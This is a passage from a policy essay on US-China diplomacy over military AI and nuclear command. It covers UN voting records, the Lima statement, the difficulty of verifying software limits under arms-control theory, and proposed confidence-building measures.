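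The White House has given less thought to international standards for these weapons. The Breaking Defense article *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, by three CNAS specialists, notes that Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan dealt mainly with private companies and largely avoided how armed forces should use AI. It describes this as a wasted opportunity, since much of the Biden administration's work on the subject was nonpartisan and Trump could have continued it.

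US nuclear planning may also give AI a larger role. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" to manage escalation in a war between great powers, according to Perry World House. A president with many limited options needs more advice on choosing among them than one deciding only whether to retaliate. AI software could compare the options quickly, and Section 1638 does not address such advice.

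### From the Political Declaration to A Coruña

The table shows how the two governments responded to the main international texts on military AI. "Not opposed" means a government neither voted against the text nor abstained.

| Text or meeting | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI summit, The Hague, February 2023 | Joined | Joined |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Sponsor | Did not join |
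| Military AI summit, Seoul, September 2024 | Joined | Did not join |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | For | Not opposed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2024 | Not opposed | Abstained |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Against | Not opposed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
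| Military AI summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not join | Did not join |

China's position has hardly moved since 2024, while the American one has reversed.

The State Department launched the Political Declaration, a non-binding list of good practices for military AI on matters such as testing, training and responsibility, in February 2023. The first version asked governments to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use, but the final version of November 2023 left this out. One likely reason is that few of the countries Washington hoped to recruit have nuclear weapons. More than 50 countries joined, but China did not.

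The Biden administration, not Trump's, dropped the nuclear clause, in the same month that Biden failed to get a similar promise from Xi at Woodside. His administration favored international forums, so a president's support for multilateral diplomacy evidently does not guarantee a nuclear rule.

The clause came up again at the military AI summits, which are separate from the UN. American allies have hosted all three. The first, in The Hague, ended with a mild "call to action" that both the United States and China supported. In Seoul, 60 of the roughly 100 governments present backed a more detailed blueprint that included human control of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media. The United States backed the blueprint, but China attended without endorsing it. Russia was absent because South Korea had not invited it after the invasion of Ukraine.

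Neither the United States nor China joined the declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department who led the Chinese delegation, explained Beijing's concept of "human-centered" military AI and called for prudence. China was therefore willing to discuss principles without endorsing the declaration, much as it had been in Seoul.

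### What changed at the United Nations

UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI are recommendations, so no government has to follow them. But every member can vote on them, first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. These voting records are a better guide to a government's policy than its speeches.

The United States voted for a general resolution on military AI in the UN General Assembly's First Committee in November 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions; North Korea and Russia voted against it (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). The United States then joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against a follow-up resolution, which the General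 Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (United Nations, 2025, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*).

The new resolution posed little threat to the American military, since its main practical result was a three-day exchange of views in Geneva. But the administration objected to what might come later. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared the resolution could be a first step towards a global regime that would control American soldiers, violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

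The same statement welcomed talks with other countries "outside the UN". But three months later, the administration declined to join the declaration from the A Coruña summit, even though the summit was outside the UN, was hosted by an ally and produced no binding rules. The objection therefore seems to extend beyond the UN to common rules written by any large group of countries.

Washington also changed its vote on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists Belarus, North Korea and Russia as opponents of that year's resolution and China among 15 countries that abstained. The United States is in neither group. In December 2025 it voted against the next version, which passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, again including China.

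### The resolution on AI in nuclear command

Mexico introduced the first UN resolution specifically on AI and nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2025. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it. RSIS points out that all the nuclear-armed states either opposed the resolution or abstained. China, India and Pakistan were among those that abstained in the earlier committee vote on 31 October, according to the UN record.

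In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems". It urges the nuclear powers to publish policies stating that these systems will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own. It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons.

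France delivered a joint statement explaining why the three Western nuclear powers opposed the resolution. They are very unlikely to have objected to human control itself, since all three had promised it in 2022. But their promise covers critical actions, while the resolution applies the requirement to whole systems. The preamble also calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is awkward for governments that rely on deterrence for their security. Switzerland supported the resolution but also criticized its drafting, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. It said the text did not properly consider what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular and could have better explained how AI might reduce the risk of war.

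China's abstention resembles its refusal in Seoul. This resolution, too, covers more than the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it calls for governments to publish policies on systems that Beijing keeps secret.

In the resolution, the Assembly took note of the Lima statement, which it called the American and Chinese affirmation of 16 November 2024, and urged other countries to make similar ones. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows that the United States, Britain, France and Russia had asked for votes on the text. Only two paragraphs received separate votes, and neither was the one on Lima. Trump's diplomats therefore opposed the resolution without singling out the reference to Biden's agreement. This is weak evidence that they still accept the agreement, because delegations often don't contest paragraphs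 they care little about.

Washington and Beijing also differed in the separate votes. In one, seven countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Russia and Israel, opposed putting the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, while China abstained. The majority prevailed, so the subject was due to return in the session that opened in September 2026. AI in nuclear command can therefore still be discussed at the UN despite American opposition, but talks without the nuclear powers' consent can't produce a rule they will follow.

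### The treaty conference of May 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five countries (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) to have nuclear weapons and obliges them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Members normally meet every five years to review the treaty, and by custom they need consensus to adopt a final document. Perry World House reports that the 2026 conference ended on 22 May without a final document, although the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

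A final document with a sentence on AI would have been valuable because all five governments would have had to accept it. The Americans had the wording ready in their own national report. But the conference failed to agree on much older and more basic points, so its failure is weak evidence about AI. It was also the third conference in a row to fail, after 2015 under Obama and 2022 under Biden, so America First can't be the main explanation.

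Washington and Beijing also blame different things for the state of disarmament. In the First Committee in November 2025, the American delegate said the obstacle was that China and Russia refused serious arms control while China expanded its forces quickly and in secret, not "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the same committee that treaties and multilateral forums "must be strengthened, not weakened", and objected to countries withdrawing from them.

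China supports multilateral forums less in its votes than in its speeches. In October 2026 it voted against Japan's yearly resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, which passed by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. The United States abstained, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Abstaining is not support, but it put the United States closer to the majority than China.

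Even a successful treaty conference would have left out four of the nine nuclear-armed states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All nine belong to the General Assembly and to the Conference on Disarmament, a smaller body in Geneva that negotiates treaties by consensus.

### Has America First destroyed the forums?

On one reading of America First, Trump is destroying the forums where all the nuclear states could agree on a rule. His administration has isolated itself in UN votes. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, and Newsday reports that only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. In the Assembly's First Committee in 2025, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the nuclear test ban treaty. It also opposed a group of experts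 on verifying disarmament, mainly because of the cost.

The pattern continued in 2026. At a Security Council meeting in September, the American representative rejected global management of AI and the transfer of responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews, a Russian technology news site. The Chinese representative wanted restrictions and close cooperation. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in late November a UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, despite objections from the United States and the European Union. China voted for it, according to 72news, another Russian site. The draft covers only civilian AI, so supporting it did not restrict China's military use of AI.

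The general votes on military AI are the best evidence for this reading. Washington supported the 2024 resolution but opposed a similar one a year later, giving a reason that came directly from America First. Britain and France did not oppose the later text, so having nuclear weapons doesn't explain the American vote. The opposition does real damage because a forum on military AI could have produced definitions, such as what it means for a person to be in control, that diplomats might later have used in a nuclear agreement.

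America First is a much weaker explanation for US opposition on nuclear command itself. Britain and France also opposed the nuclear resolution, although neither government follows America First. Russia voted against it, and China would not support it. A Democratic administration might have abstained or explained its position more politely, but it would probably not have voted for a text that its two nuclear-armed allies rejected. The Biden administration had already removed the nuclear clause from the Political Declaration.

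The forums were already struggling before Trump returned, as the failed treaty conferences of 2015 and 2022 show. Researchers at Perry World House doubt that anyone could adapt the Cold War model of arms control to three nuclear powers of comparable standing. They are more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons, because governments already worry about military AI and some small steps have succeeded outside the traditional treaties. If they are right, the collapse of the old forums matters less for talks on AI than for talks on warheads.

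The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) attributes the limits of the UN resolution to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between countries with and without nuclear weapons. America First worsens the rivalry over who makes the rules, but it did not create the nuclear divide. A later president could return to the summits and change how the US votes at the UN within a year, but persuading all nine nuclear-armed states to accept a common rule would still be very hard.

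### Can Trump make deals that a Democrat could not?

The more hopeful reading is that Trump has more political freedom to make agreements with Xi than a Democrat, who would be attacked as weak. Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972 is the usual example. Nixon had been a fierce anti-communist for decades, so few Americans suspected him of sympathy with Mao.

Senate votes give the idea some support. In 1988 the Senate approved Reagan's treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. It approved Obama's New START by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, and every vote against it came from a Republican. The treaties and the decades were very different, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the president's party. But Democrats tend to support arms control whoever negotiates it, while many Republicans need a president they trust to vouch for it. Trump could probably persuade more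 of them than a Democrat could.

Trump's hostility to international forums has not prevented direct talks with Beijing. Within months of his diplomats' votes against the UN texts, he let Nvidia sell H200 chips to Chinese companies and then restarted the AI talks. Republicans would surely have punished a Democratic president for allowing the chip sales.

Still, Biden obtained the only US-Chinese statement on AI and nuclear weapons. He was an outgoing president who faced no election and had nothing to submit to the Senate. A Democrat can therefore make such a deal when it is a short political statement. The claim that a Democrat could not is more plausible for a treaty, which needs 67 Senate votes if every senator takes part, or for a deal in which the United States gives up something Republicans value, such as part of its missile defence.

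Trump has not yet used that freedom on nuclear command. He met Xi three times in 2026, and there is no public sign that he repeated the Lima sentence, although his officials reaffirmed the American half of it in May. He was well placed to overcome domestic criticism, so it is more likely that nuclear command was low on his list of priorities or that neither side raised it.

Two events in one week of November help test both readings. Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding on 20 November. The next day, a conference on autonomous weapons ended with countries agreeing to up to two more years of talks. Around 100 countries had supported regulating weapons with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among the large arms producers that opposed this, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

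The administration was thus willing to accept human involvement as a principle between two leaders but resisted a binding rule on a closely related subject. Both readings predict this. The first also explains why nobody wrote the principle down, since an administration that distrusts rules has little reason to turn a conversation into a text with definitions. The second explains why the conversation took place at all. The useful part of the second reading will remain unproven for nuclear weapons until Trump and Xi put something in writing.

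A deal between two leaders, like the Lima statement, can lapse quietly once either leaves office. Rules signed by many governments are also easy to ignore, but other signatories keep citing them after an American election.

### What allies and smaller states fear

Most American allies avoided choosing between Washington and the UN majority. The record of the committee vote on AI in nuclear command shows that all 29 NATO members other than the United States, Britain and France abstained, as did Japan and South Korea. These countries rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, so they are reluctant to vote for rules that Washington rejects. Australia also relies on this protection but voted in favour.

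Japan said it abstained because the risks of AI must be balanced against its opportunities, and that it wanted to continue the dialogue with Mexico. Japan, Canada and Belgium had already voted to put the subject on the 2026 agenda. South Korea, which had hosted the Seoul summit, voted against a paragraph listing technical faults of AI that could lead to accidental nuclear use. The allies seem to want a discussion that includes the nuclear powers, but they can't have one while the United States, their main protector, opposes even putting the subject on the agenda.

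US allies also have practical reasons to want common standards. The CNAS specialists note that Japan, South Korea, Australia and the NATO countries are investing heavily in military AI that will have to work with American systems. Allied officers would need to know, for example, whether a person had assessed an American warning before it reached them. If Washington settles such questions with Beijing alone, its allies may learn the answer only after the two leaders have agreed.

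A private deal could also affect allies who took no part in it. China has already suspended nuclear talks because of Taiwan, and Japan or South Korea might reasonably fear that Beijing would ask for changes to American deployments in Asia in return for a promise on AI, though there is no public sign of such an exchange so far. European governments are meanwhile looking for more protection from within Europe. President Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal and do more to defend its neighbours with it, according to Perry World House. A rule agreed between Trump and Xi would not cover French weapons, although France has made its own promise to keep them under human control.

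Smaller states have a more basic complaint, which is that the countries with nuclear weapons are writing the rules for everybody's survival. Egypt voted for Mexico's resolution but regretted that the sponsors had made it much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear powers, which "elected to turn their back" anyway. Zimbabwe (2025) stressed that its vote did not permit any use of nuclear weapons and that humans must keep complete control until the weapons are gone. These governments see a better-supervised arsenal as a temporary improvement and worry that the nuclear powers will treat it as a substitute for disarmament.

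The Shenzhen meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin will not have calmed them. Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit* says the three also pledged closer cooperation on AI, which other accounts of their declaration leave out. Three leaders can agree faster than 193 governments, and these three together control about nine tenths of the world's nuclear warheads. But nothing they decided would bind India and Pakistan, whose warning times are far shorter.

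## Could a limit on AI in nuclear systems be checked?

If Trump and Xi put the Lima sentence into a joint text, neither government could tell whether the other was keeping to it. Arms control treaties usually cover things a satellite can photograph or an inspector can count, such as missiles, bombers and submarines. A program that advises a leader on a nuclear launch is a file on a computer, in a building no foreigner may enter, and an operator can copy, replace or delete it in minutes. Checking that the other side keeps an agreement, known as verification, is therefore much harder for software than for missiles. How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids and what either side would gain by cheating.

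### Why inspection often prevents a deal

Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to build weapons that cancel each other out, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a government can always prove it is complying by letting its rival inspect. Inspections are a problem, though, because they also reveal things unrelated to the agreement.

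Their argument begins with the temptation to cheat. Leaving aside the discount they apply to future gains, a government will keep a deal if

chance of exposure × value of the deal ≥ expected gain from cheating − cost of cheating.

In an invented example, a deal is worth 10 units to the two sides together, and cheating uses up 1 unit and brings an expected gain of 4. The chance of exposure must then be at least (4 − 1) ÷ 10, or 30 per cent. If the expected gain is 9, it must be at least 80 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Spies and satellites may be enough to meet it, in which case the two sides can make a deal without inspections.

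If monitoring from outside is not enough, the government under suspicion has to let inspectors in. Inspectors may then learn where its forces are weak, and beyond some point their own government would rather use that knowledge in a war or an arms race than keep the deal. The security requirement is that inspection stop short of this point. Suppose a state can safely allow enough access to give a 50 per cent chance of exposing cheating. A deal that needs a 30 per cent chance is possible, but one that needs 80 per cent is not, even though both sides would be better off with it. In a separate appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

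In this model, distrust alone does not prevent a deal. If inspections revealed only whether the other side was complying, even bitter enemies could always agree on some level of inspection, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Many of the disputes concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. He had reason to worry about his safety, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was trying to overthrow him. Inspecting a nuclear command centre would raise the same problem, since any forbidden software would be running in the place that a country most needs to protect in a war. Americans therefore could not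 infer that Beijing was cheating if it refused to admit inspectors.

### A missile silo and a launch-advice program

Missile silos are close to ideal for arms control. These deep concrete shafts take many months to build and have no civilian use, and satellites can photograph the work without the owner's permission. In 2021 American researchers found about 300 new Chinese silos in commercial satellite images. If a treaty allowed each country 100 silos, the other would probably notice a 101st long before it held a missile. The photographs would show little about the missile's accuracy or how its crew receives orders, so checking the limit would do little harm to the owner's security.

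Even missiles can be hard to check. Satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so New START allowed inspectors to look at the front of a missile while covers hid the design of the warheads. The intermediate-range missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev banned in 1987 were also hard to monitor, because they were small and travelled on mobile launchers. According to Coe and Vaynman, American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised that they could not accept such visits to their own factories. They later devised a sensor, for use at a single Soviet factory, that could recognise a banned missile as it left without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. This gave them less information than the original plan would have, but enough to make a deal.

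If an agreement forbade software from recommending nuclear use to a leader, Chinese inspectors visiting an American command centre would have to search every computer that might run such software, including those at backup sites and on aircraft. They would also have to establish what the permitted programs do, because one that sorts warning data might need only a small change to rank the president's options. For AI that learns from data, they would have to test the program on realistic simulated attacks, because its behaviour depends on a huge set of learned numbers that nobody can interpret just by reading the code.

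These tests would reveal what American sensors can detect, how certain the system must be before it raises an alarm, and which responses American planners have prepared. With that knowledge, China could design an attack that the software would misread. The inspectors still could not be sure of much, because the staff might reinstall the forbidden program after the inspection. The agreement would need almost complete access, but neither military could safely allow more than a little, so under the model no deal with inspections is possible.

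The 1987 sensor suggests a way around this, at least in principle. A sealed device might confirm that a computer was running only approved software and reveal nothing else about it. But the device would have to connect to the command system, and each military would suspect the other of using it to spy or interfere. Coe and Vaynman also suggest an outside monitor who would report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust the monitor to be honest and to keep out the other's spies, and the experience in Iraq gives them little reason for that trust.

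### When military and civilian AI look alike

A ship with heavy guns is obviously a warship, but the same AI model can summarise a company's accounts or a report on enemy missiles. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined how two features of 24 military technologies affected arms control: how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, closer inspection is necessary. Widespread use makes inspection more dangerous, because a visit to check one weapon can expose many others.

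| Military and civilian uses | Extent of use | Example | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Limits with several workable ways to check them |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Nuclear technology | Agreements with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Warships | Limits that rely on intelligence or restricted visits |
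| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Drones and cyber weapons | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last of these combinations a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of ballistic missiles, partly because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as military ones. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in silos and launching larger space rockets from well-known pads, so American intelligence could easily tell them apart, and Washington stopped asking for inspections. Satellites became harder to distinguish from weapons as they grew more versatile, because a spacecraft that could dock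 with another to repair it could also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the American space shuttle to be counted as a weapon.

Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites with making limits on missiles possible, while Vaynman and Volpe think the change in the rockets themselves mattered more. The second explanation is less encouraging for AI. Better surveillance will not help much if a military program looks exactly like a civilian one. Armed forces that buy commercial models are making the two more alike.

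Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone and doubt that governments can control it by treaty. Their prediction is about AI in general, and their data do not test it. They left out technologies that only support weapons, such as communications, and software in nuclear command is one of these. Many countries let inspectors into civilian reactors and fuel plants, but those inspectors do not go into command centres, where the secrets are far more valuable and many of the networks also serve conventional forces. These differences weaken the argument that nuclear command is a narrow use that could be inspected as nuclear energy is.

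Vaynman and Volpe recommend that governments focus more on limiting how states use such technologies than on limiting what they possess, because others can sometimes observe the effects of use. The drawback is that nobody can respond until the damage is done. This is an overwhelming problem for a ban on launching nuclear weapons without a human order, because the first visible violation would be a nuclear strike. Even then, the victim could not tell whether a person had ordered it.

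The approach suits a ban on AI attacks against nuclear command networks much better. Of the four possible limits, this is the only one for which evidence of a violation would be on the victim's own computers, so each government can search for intruders without access to its rival's systems. However, an intruder might remain hidden for years, and the victim might struggle to prove who was responsible or whether the attacker had used AI. The ban would be easier to enforce if it covered every cyberattack on nuclear command, because the victim would not have to prove that AI was involved.

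### Why governments wait to limit new technology

Governments could in theory avoid some of these problems by agreeing on limits before they build anything, but they seldom do. *Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper by the political scientist Justin Canfil (2019, revised May 2026), attributes this to secrecy. A country that leads in a technology hides its work so that others cannot copy it. But if its rivals hide their work too, the leader cannot tell how quickly they are catching up, so it sees no reason to give up its advantage. By the time it discovers that its lead is disappearing, the technology is usually in use or close to it, and the leader may be stuck in a race it can't win.

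An early limit appeals only to a government that expects its lead to be short. Canfil tests this argument on weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and on agreements since 1850 that restricted weapons in advance. Perry World House cites his 2026 article *The Opacity Trap* for the related point that states like to keep their options open while still adopting a technology.

The argument fits American policy fairly well. A government that believes it is ahead, as Bessent says the United States is, has little reason to limit its military software. China does not know how far ahead American nuclear command is, and Chinese secrecy keeps Washington equally uncertain. Each may prefer to wait until it knows more, but it will learn little by waiting if both keep their programmes hidden.

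Canfil's explanation applies better to warning and advice, where each side hopes AI will give it an advantage, than to the launch decision. Leaders do not want to hand that decision to a machine, so neither country has a lead to protect, and the two were able to agree in Lima on human control of the decision before anyone was known to have built a system to make it.

### What a rival could check from outside

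Governments can check some things without inspecting each other's nuclear command systems, and published doctrine is the easiest. If both countries stated which tasks they forbid AI to perform, each could compare the other's text with its own, ask about vague terms and notice when a sentence was removed. Doctrine does not show what the software does, however, and a secret order could contradict it. It is also better evidence about the United States than about China, because members of Congress, auditors and journalists may expose an American programme that breaks the published rules. Coe and Vaynman found the same imbalance in the Cold War, when the United States wanted inspections partly because it believed its own openness put it at a disadvantage.

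Each side could also declare some of its procedures, such as requiring at least two people to examine a warning before it reaches the leader and showing them satellite and radar data separately. The other government would learn where human judgement is supposed to enter the process and would have something specific to ask about after a false alarm, but it would not learn how strongly a program's assessment influences those people. The declaration would have to leave out names, places and the exact chain of succession, because an enemy could use them to plan an attack on the leadership.

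Staffing and exercises offer some evidence of whether people follow the procedures. Each country's intelligence agencies already watch the other's military exercises, and the two governments could also disclose how many crews take part and how long they have to assess a simulated warning. If a country's forces always responded within seconds, its rival would have good reason to suspect automation. A slower response would be mildly reassuring, but even a full crew can approve whatever the machine recommends, and outsiders cannot see what is on their screens. A government could also stage a careful exercise for foreign observers and run its real system differently.

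With shared testing standards, the two sides could examine the quality of software without exchanging it. They might agree on a set of unclassified cases, including the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and each could report how often its warning software raised a false alarm on them. They might test advice software by asking it the same question several times and checking whether its answers agreed. The results would show what error rate each government considers acceptable, but would not prove that either government had reported honestly or tested the version it uses. Developers could also train a program to pass a known test, so good results would be weaker evidence of quality than they appeared.

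Bessent said in September 2026 that he wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", but Lonergan points out that neither the SI Dialogue nor the incident channel has any means of verification or enforcement. The checks described here would make deception harder, though they would not amount to verification either. A government that wanted to cheat would have to keep its doctrine, exercises and test results consistent with one another. In the model, this modestly raises the chance of exposure with little loss of security. That may be enough when a government has little to gain by cheating, but not when it badly wants the forbidden software.

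### Does AI change too fast for an agreement?

Negotiators may take years to finish a text, while AI companies release new models every few months. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) discusses this "pacing problem" in American AI law and argues that it is often best to wait and see where problems arise. That view has some historical support. CNAS observes that governments correctly foresaw the dangers of poison gas and air attack around 1900, but often wrote rules that did not suit the weapons that later emerged.

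Perry World House considers the objection overstated. Its researchers argue that the relevant pace is that of military adoption, which takes years. A military has to fit a new capability into its training, doctrine and routines before benefiting much from it. Nuclear forces are especially slow. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in part of its nuclear command system until 2019.

The reply is convincing for warning systems, which engineers must connect to satellites and radars and test at length. It is less convincing for advice, because a staff officer can use a new language model the day it becomes available, and a supplier can change an installed model by sending an update. Perry World House also gives no figures for how long absorption takes. Its argument probably holds for the formal command system but not for chatbots that may help write related papers.

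Careful wording can deal with much of the rest. A rule about "neural networks" might be out of date in ten years, but a rule that no machine may start a launch without a human order would apply to any technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 similarly bans toxic chemicals intended as weapons, whatever their formula, so it covered the nerve agents called novichok even before its members added them to its lists in 2019. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil 2026), a study of when new weapons disrupt existing law, includes novichok as one of its two cases. Governments can also agree to review the text every few years.

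Negotiators lose little by choosing a broad rule about human control over a narrower one. The broad rule is harder to verify because it gives inspectors nothing specific to look for, but inspectors are unlikely to get into a nuclear command centre under any wording. Negotiators also have reason to act soon, because a government will be much less willing to remove a program once crews have trained with it and engineers have built other systems around it.

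### What is an uncheckable pledge worth?

A promise that nobody can check may still be useful if neither side wants to break it. The ban on automatic launch is the clearest candidate, because leaders want to keep the launch decision for themselves and a machine that launched by mistake could lead to the destruction of the country that built it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if a government expects no gain from cheating, the chance of detection needed to deter it falls to zero.

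Coe and Vaynman set aside cases where a state would not arm even without an agreement, because no agreement would then be necessary. By the same reasoning, a pledge against automatic launch would be unnecessary, since neither government intends to automate launch. But in their model, each side knows the other's interests, and real governments do not. American planners might come to believe that China was building an automatic retaliation system, and consider building one in response. A public pledge would give them some reason to doubt that belief and a basis for asking Beijing about it. The pledge would be only weak evidence, since a government building such a system would make the same promise.

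A pledge can also affect the government that makes it. Officials who oppose a risky system can cite the president's promise, and contractors have less reason to propose one. This effect is probably stronger in Washington, where Congress has already endorsed a similar rule, than in Beijing. Outsiders know little about how the Chinese government settles such arguments.

Critics doubt that rivals keep such promises. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that is critical of arms control, argues that Washington ignores violations to protect the negotiating process and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The Soviet Union set the worst precedent when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

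But Soviet leaders believed those weapons would be useful, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing seems to want a machine that can start a nuclear war. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, is a closer comparison. It has no verification provisions, but Vaynman and Volpe note that American officials expected their own intelligence to detect a Soviet violation. No country is known to have broken that ban, though in 2024 Washington accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in space. The United States would also lose very little if it alone kept a promise not to automate nuclear launch, because keeping a human in control is already its policy.

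The pledge is least reliable in a severe crisis, when a government might suddenly want an automatic system and its rival could not detect the change. But engineers would need time to build and test such a system, so a pledge that had discouraged them from starting in peacetime would still be of some use.

The sceptics have a better case on warning and advice, because both militaries expect AI to help them there. A government could promise that no program would recommend nuclear use, then keep using one and call it a data-sorting tool. Its rival would probably never find out. A rival that believed the promise might also assume in a crisis that people on the other side were weighing the evidence slowly, when they were acting on a machine's advice.

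## Which further agreements have been proposed, and how realistic are they?

American and Chinese experts have proposed at least six steps beyond the Lima statement, and the first three would require little of either military. Trump and Xi could repeat the Lima sentence in writing, officials could define its main terms, and both governments could use the new incident channel for AI faults that affect nuclear command. A ban on AI interference with command networks would be harder, because it would restrict plans for a conventional war. A treaty limiting software is unrealistic for now, but a short binding agreement to warn each other may be achievable.

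| Step | What the governments would do | What they would give up | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reaffirmation | Trump and Xi repeat the Lima sentence in one text | Almost nothing | Good, if either side asks for it |
| Shared definitions | Officials agree what "human control" and a few other terms mean | Freedom to interpret their promise | Fair for a short list |
| Incident channel | Each side reports AI faults that affect nuclear warning or command | Secrecy about its own mistakes | Fair on paper, doubtful in a crisis |
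| Ban on interference | Neither side uses AI against the other's nuclear command | Some wartime cyber options | Possible as a brief declaration |
| Five-power pledge | Russia, Britain and France join | Little for Britain and France | Depends on Russia |
| Binding treaty | Each side accepts legal duties | Flexibility, and perhaps secrecy | Poor for limits on software, better for warnings |

### Who is making the proposals

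Most of the detailed ideas come from Track II dialogues, in which experts from two countries meet unofficially and pass their conclusions to their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held one on AI and national security since October 2019, more than four years before officials met in Geneva.

Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, offers the two delegations a common way to describe an AI crisis. A trigger leads a machine to act, the action does harm, and the injured country responds, perhaps also with AI. The trigger may be an error that engineers can identify, an error they can't explain, or natural interference with a signal, such as the sunlight in the Soviet false alarm of 1983. A government may also cause the crisis, deliberately or by accident, by using AI to disrupt or destroy something.

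Sisson then asks which causes the two countries should deal with first. They could rank the causes by probability times seriousness, but nobody can estimate the probability. They could count the scenarios in which each cause leads to a crisis, but they would miss any that nobody has foreseen. Or they could start with the technology closest to use, but that requires guessing how fast products will develop. She finds no reason to trust one method over the others. The choice matters less for nuclear command, because the possible harm is so great that even a very small probability would put it near the top.

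Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues for judging the new dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures. She points out that neither arrangement would slow AI development in either country or change which is ahead. This makes them easier to accept than arms control and largely avoids the problem of inspectors learning too much. She thinks Cold War experience is useful but expects the rivalry and the technology to create new difficulties.

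CNAS (2024) studied such measures for uncrewed ships and aircraft. It saw promise in building on existing safety rules at sea and in the air, but found that successful measures have been rare. Results are therefore likely to be modest, but a measure of this kind may still be worth trying because the two sides usually lose little if it fails.

Perry World House (2026) announced a two-year, $385,000 project in February, led by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Fiona Cunningham. Half of the project covers US-China nuclear relations, and the other half covers a possible roadmap between the two countries for using AI and other new technologies. In its launch paper, Perry World House says it wants measures that Beijing and different kinds of American leaders could accept. This is a sensible test, because the Lima statement has already lasted longer than the administration that negotiated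 it.

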